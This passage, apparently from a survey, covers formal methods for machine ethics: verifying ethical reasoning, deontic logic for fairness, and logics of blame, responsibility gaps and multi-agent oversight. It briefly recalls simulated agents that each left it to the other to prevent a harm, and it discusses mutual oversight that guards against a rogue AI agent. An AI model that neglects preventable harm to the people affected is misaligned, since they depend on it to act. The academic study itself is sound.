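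Their repair probably does not fix the simplified model they print. The doctrine also requires the agent to intend something good. The home intends only two consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave, and the model gives neither a positive value. If a consequence with no listed value counts as zero, the home would not evacuate people even in daylight. This second fault strengthens their argument, because the model is only a few lines long and experts had already examined it for faults.

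Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property:

- Some properties test whether the program implements its moral theory correctly. Usually this means that it always picks the least unethical option according to the theory, as in the aircraft and robot checks.
- Other properties test whether the theory and the values in it are the right ones, by means of scenarios in which people know what should happen. For example, the home should always evacuate when there is a fire, whether it is day or night and whatever else is going on.

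The scenario tests would have caught the fault in the smart home. They work only where people agree on the answer, so they can't settle a trolley problem. But a designer can use them to rule out a program that gets easy cases wrong. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home that learns its users' values could repeat the tests whenever those values change, and raise an alarm if it fails one. They present the two categories as a first step and ask other researchers to work out a more systematic list.

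### Checking systems that judge people

Requirements for other kinds of software often concern what must happen over time, such as deleting personal data after use. Deontic temporal logic combines operators for obligation (O), permission and prohibition with temporal operators such as G ("always"). For example, G(refuse → O explain) could mean that whenever a bank's program refuses a loan, it ought to explain why.

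*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports that Priya and Rao used such a logic in 2025 to state requirements of fairness and explainability. They applied it to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and tested the requirements with an automated theorem prover. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies the same kind of logic to a study of mental health based on financial data. It draws ethical requirements from the study's ethics review, a data protection assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act, and turns them into constraints that a program can check. These constraints cover data collection and modelling but not deployment.

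The logic uses statements that are either true or false, but fairness is often a matter of degree. If a program makes more mistakes about one group than about another, somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as unfair before a theorem prover can use that information. A proof that a system is fair therefore depends on that threshold as well as on the system.

### Checks throughout development

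Drechsler and Plump want to use formal checks from the start of an AI system's development. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues that a language model should learn values from the start of training rather than near the end. In Drechsler and Plump's version, Formal Raising, people would write selected values as properties that a program can check. The results would feed back into training, for instance as good and bad examples or as exercises on cases where the properties conflict.

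The implementation so far is a short C program that compares actions. Each action has a list of true-or-false properties, such as whether it endangers a life or involves a lie. A table gives each property a priority and marks some as hard. The program rejects an action that violates a hard property if an alternative violates none. Otherwise it counts violations from the highest priority down, the same rule that selected the left turn on the runway.

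When an attacker asks where somebody is, the program chooses to lie, because protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has 50. Cointe and colleagues' agent would have told the truth in the similar case from Constant if it could not refuse to answer. Drechsler and Plump point out that their table needs no exception for lies that save lives, since the result follows from the priorities. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide.

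The table also shows how easily a policy can go wrong. It makes non-discrimination a hard property but does not do the same for protecting life, so the program would endanger somebody's life to avoid a discriminatory act. Drechsler and Plump say the ordering is only illustrative. Even so, a proof that the program follows its table would not reveal this kind of mistake.

Their examples show that the comparison works on a few actions that are already labelled. They do not report a formal proof about the C program or an AI model trained with its help. They leave verifier-guided training to future work, so there is no evidence yet that Formal Raising makes a model behave better.

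Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They suggest checking its interactions with other things, such as its use of software tools. This could work well for a rule that the model must have authorisation before taking a dangerous action, if the designer can list the dangerous actions in advance. A rule against manipulating people is much harder to check, because a person or another program first has to judge whether a conversation was manipulative.

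## The polluted lake: blame when several agents choose together

Three factories, A, B and C, stand on the shore of a lake. Each can dump its waste in the water or pay to have it taken away, and the fish die if at least two factories dump. All three dump, and the fish die. Each manager can truthfully say that the fish would have died even if their own factory had not dumped.

The models so far mostly deal with what an agent should do. To work out who is responsible afterwards, logicians have used the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Some of the papers call this Frankfurt's definition, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who discussed the principle in 1969 but argued against it.

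### Who could have prevented it

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, take "could have done otherwise" to mean having a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the other agents do. ATL requires the same kind of guarantee. Their games last one round, and a play consists of one action by each agent together with the outcome. The formula B_C φ means that coalition C is blamable for φ. It is true in a play if two conditions hold:

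- φ is true in that play.
- The members of C have a combination of actions that makes φ false in every play in which they take it.

When C has only one member, this is counterfactual responsibility. Naumov and Tao's example is a man in California whose young grandson found his gun and accidentally shot a two-year-old cousin. Hiding the gun would have guaranteed that she lived, so the grandfather is blamable for her death, although leaving it out did not make her death certain.

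At the lake, no single factory can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other two might both dump. But any two factories can guarantee it by both holding back. So whenever the fish die, every pair of factories is blamable and no single factory is. This is a responsibility gap, meaning a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible under the definition. The same gap occurs if Ann and Bob, who each had a button to push, both fail to push, because only the two together could have guaranteed that both buttons were pushed.

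Blaming pairs doesn't help the inspector much. If only A and B dump, the pair of A and C is still blamable even though C held back, because A and C could have saved the fish by both holding back. Under one of Naumov and Tao's axioms, a coalition that is blamable for φ in one play is blamable in every play in which φ is true, whatever its members did.

Another test is whether one agent could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently while the other agents' actions stayed the same. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, call this passive responsibility. If exactly two factories dump, each of them is responsible and the third is not, as most people would expect. If all three dump, no single factory could have prevented the pollution, so by this test the extra polluter clears the other two of responsibility.

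An agent who contributed only partly to a harm can also escape blame under the fixed test. In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies made the difference. If 80 kilograms are enough, only the first did, although the second would typically count as a contributing cause in law.

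### Choosing in turn

Suppose the factories decide in the order A, B, C, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A still cannot guarantee that the fish survive, but B now can if A has not dumped, and C can if exactly one of the others has dumped.

| Factories that dump | Made the difference, others fixed | Could have guaranteed survival, choosing at once | Could have guaranteed survival, choosing in turn |
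|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | nobody | nobody |
| A and C | A and C | nobody | C |
| B and C | B and C | nobody | B and C |
| all three | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Taking turns halves the gap, from four cases to two. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that the order also matters. In its example, a salsa team has to send a man and a woman in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes independently and none match, but nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it a defect, because each person can leave the problem to the other.

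Sometimes a responsibility gap remains no matter who decides first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. So neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner turns out to have been innocent.

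### Responsibility for the gap

Another remedy is to ask who could have prevented the gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an agent second-order responsible if the outcome falls in the gap and the agent had a strategy to keep it out. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If not, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for that gap.

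At the lake, the outcomes left in the gap are those in which A and B both dump. Either agent could have avoided these outcomes by holding back, so both are second-order responsible and no second-order gap remains. Other cases require a third order or higher. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed order, and at least one combination of actions is harmless, then n orders are enough.

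The drawback is that blame can become very indirect, even for a factory that kills the fish on its own. Suppose a single dump is enough to kill the fish, and only A dumps. A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B or C might have dumped later. B and C could not have saved them, because A had already dumped. Strangely, A is then only third-order responsible, meaning that it could have prevented a situation in which nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

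Checking how many orders are needed is also hard. For a mechanism written as a formula, deciding whether d orders close the gap is Π_{2d+1}-complete. This is as hard as deciding whether a statement that starts with "for every" and has 2d + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" is true. Each further order adds two blocks, which as far as anyone knows makes the problem harder. If the mechanism is written out as a tree, an earlier method by Qi Shi takes time polynomial in the number of final outcomes, but twenty factories with two options each have over a million outcomes. Checking for diffusion is easier than checking for a first-order gap (Π₂ against Π₃). Oddly, checking that a mechanism has neither is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

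A simpler repair is to blame whoever makes the harm certain, which is the kind of responsibility that stit logic expresses. If A dumps and then B dumps, B makes the fish's death certain. When agents act one after another and a harm that was avoidable at the start occurs, one of them must have made it unavoidable, so someone is always to blame under this rule. In the clemency case it is the board, which seems right. But at the lake it is B and not A, although A did the same thing a moment earlier.

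### Arranging for someone to be responsible

A designer can also change the rules in advance. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, consider three factories that must each dump once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law needs three bans, one for each day, to rule this out. Banning only factory A from dumping on the first day is enough to ensure that somebody is always responsible if the fish die. If all three dump on the first day, A has broken the law. If all three dump on another day, B and C are both responsible, because either could have prevented the deaths by dumping on the first day and relying on A to obey the law. Finding the smallest such law is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large cases, but efficient approximations exist.

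Closing every responsibility gap can require concentrating power, which most people would not want with nuclear weapons. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a president authorises a missile strike and two officers must then turn their keys. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since any of them could have stopped the launch. If an officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Jiang and Naumov cite a proof that, when everyone knows all the earlier choices, every outcome has somebody responsible for it only if, on every path through the mechanism, some agent at some point can settle the decision either way.

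*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, August 2026) proposes a stricter requirement that applies only to harmful outcomes. A mechanism ensures k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible whenever harm occurs. In the paper's example, six factories discharge in order into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and four loads in one lake kill its fish. If a single AI agent controls all six factories, it can always spread the loads evenly, so it is responsible for any deaths, but no other agent can correct its mistakes. If instead one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, each can put one load in each lake, and the other can then add at most two to any lake. Either agent can therefore save the fish alone, so both are responsible if the fish die.

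Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a division or determines that none exists. The original lake allows two-oversight if control can depend on earlier choices. For example, company X can decide for A and company Y for B. If exactly one of them dumps, the company that did not dump decides for C. Each company can then guarantee the fish's survival by never dumping.

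Two-oversight is the diffusion that Jiang and Naumov count as a defect, and Naumov is an author of both papers. Two-oversight protects against one faulty or rogue agent only if the other agent uses its power to prevent the harm. In the insulin simulation, the selfish Hal and Carla each left it to the other to prevent the harm.

### A forced and knowing choice

Blame also fails to capture what makes some choices hard. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) compares two diagrams. In the first, an agent can choose L, which kills Alice, or R, which kills Bob. The second adds an action N, which kills one of them, but nothing determines which.

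If Alice dies, the agent is blamable for her death in both diagrams, because R would have prevented it. The agent is not blamable in either diagram for the fact that somebody died, because no action would have prevented that. But the agent must knowingly choose a victim only in the first diagram. Naumov and Yew say that a coalition C faces a dilemma between the statements in a set X, written [C : X], if every strategy of C guarantees a particular statement in X and no smaller set has this property. The first diagram meets this condition for the set {Alice dies, Bob dies}, but the second does not, because N guarantees neither statement.

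They use the same two diagrams to prove that no formula about blame can define a dilemma. N can lead to either death, so L and R already prevent everything it prevents, and adding it does not change which statements about blame are true.

For games with imperfect information, the definition of a dilemma also requires that the agent can tell which action kills whom. This requirement fits the idea of a hard choice, but it makes dilemmas easy to escape. An agent that picks N still ensures that somebody dies. The definition also contains no moral test, so a choice between tea and coffee meets it.

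Naumov and Yew add a cost of sacrifice to each action and a limit on what each agent will sacrifice. If four actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, each action's cost is the number of deaths above the unavoidable 5, so the costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2. An agent with a limit of 0 considers only the first and third actions. An absolutely prohibited action has infinite cost.

In their traffic example, two self-driving cars are heading for four pedestrians and cannot stop. One car faces a dilemma. It can pull right into a bus, which is certain to kill the car's passengers and some people on the bus. If it doesn't, either the pedestrians die or there is a different collision, depending on what the other car does. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that a car should save the people inside it first, a policy the company later retracted. That policy rules out pulling right, because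 doing so would kill the car's passengers. The car then has only one option and no dilemma, but people outside it are no safer.

### Using responsibility to choose

An agent can also consider before acting what it might be held responsible for. In Parker and colleagues' model, each value is a formula about a finite sequence of events, such as "the fish never die". The values are ranked, and the agent compares outcomes by the same rule the unmanned aircraft uses, except that it counts satisfied values as well as violated ones.

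Having several values complicates blame. Suppose Anna, a cleaning robot, had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and did neither. She could have avoided either failure but not both, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for both. Parker and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative strategy would have avoided all of them.

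To choose a strategy, the agent works out what it would be responsible for under every possible choice by the other agents. Suppose factory A values living fish above saving money.

| Other factories that dump | If A dumps | If A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| none | fish live, money saved | fish live |
| one | fish die, money saved | fish live |
| two | fish die, money saved | fish die |

Neither action dominates the other. A may be responsible for the fish's death if it dumps, but at worst for the expense if it holds back. It should therefore hold back, even though this guarantees nothing. Parker and colleagues generalise this reasoning in their main result, which is that the strategies that minimise both of their forms of responsibility are exactly those that no other strategy dominates and that minimise the agent's greatest possible regret. Regret here is how far the outcome falls short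 of what the agent could have achieved.

The second form of responsibility allows for excuses. For a single value, an agent is liable for an outcome only if some alternative strategy would have prevented it and is at least as good as the agent's own strategy whatever the others do. This seems too generous, because it excuses A for killing the fish even though A ranks the fish above the money. A has an excuse because holding back is worse for it when nobody else dumps, since it then pays to remove its waste for no benefit. Minimising regret also ignores probability. If B and C nearly always dump, A will usually pay to remove its waste and the fish will die anyway.

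### Dividing the blame

Under the tests above, an agent is either responsible or not. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead divides responsibility into shares. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, do the same for agents whose actions have uncertain results. They use the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to a group, taken over all the orders in which the group could form.

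In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For the second car, the probability is 0.6. To find the first car's share:

1. Suppose the second car brakes. The probability of a crash is 0.6 if the first car does not brake and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it does, so not braking adds 0.48.
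2. Suppose the second car does not brake. The probability is 1 if the first car does not brake and 0.2 if it does, so not braking adds 0.8.
3. The average is 0.64.

The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, since a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked. The first car is more responsible because its braking would have been more likely to work. But this means that poor brakes reduce an owner's share, unless the model also includes the decision not to repair them.

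In the lake example, the method gives each factory a third of the responsibility if all three dump. If only A and B dump, each gets half and C gets none. This avoids both the gap and the blame for C that came from considering pairs.

Mu and Najib also extend a probabilistic relative of ATL with statements about degrees of responsibility, and show that model checking stays in PSPACE. They also consider agents that weigh responsibility against reward, and look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Finding these equilibria is also in PSPACE when the goals are to reach or avoid certain states. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

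### Could have done otherwise

As Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge, Frankfurt constructed cases in which his principle fails. In a version for the lake, a single factory has enough waste to kill the fish. Someone has secretly fitted a device that will open the waste valve if the manager decides to keep it shut. The manager opens the valve himself, so the device does nothing. He could not have saved the fish, so he is not responsible under the definition, but most people would hold him responsible.

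One reply is to blame him for opening the valve of his own accord, which he could have avoided. Naumov and Tao's formulas can express this because they describe actions as well as outcomes. But this makes him responsible for how the fish died, and still not for their death.

The definition also blames people who had a poor alternative, such as a clerk who hands over money at gunpoint but could have refused. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) deals with such cases by making blame a matter of degree, measured by the cost of sacrifice. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. By their definition, the uncle is responsible, because driving on would have prevented the collision, and the lorry driver is not, because the lorry could not have stopped. Under the driving rules in RSS, the lorry driver should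 have kept a safe distance. The model starts too late to include that choice, so the verdict depends on the starting point the modeller chooses.

The definition does not refer to intention. A factory that dumps to kill the fish gets the same verdict as one that dumps to save money. This suits negligence, as in the case of the gun, but it leaves out the distinction between a means and a side effect, on which the doctrine of double effect depends.

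The basic definition is not enough, because it leaves out what agents know. By that definition, the rescuers at the flooded mine who rightly block neither shaft are blamable for the lowest miner's death, since blocking the correct shaft would have saved him, even though they could not have known which one that was. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, extend their logic to games in which agents do not see everything.
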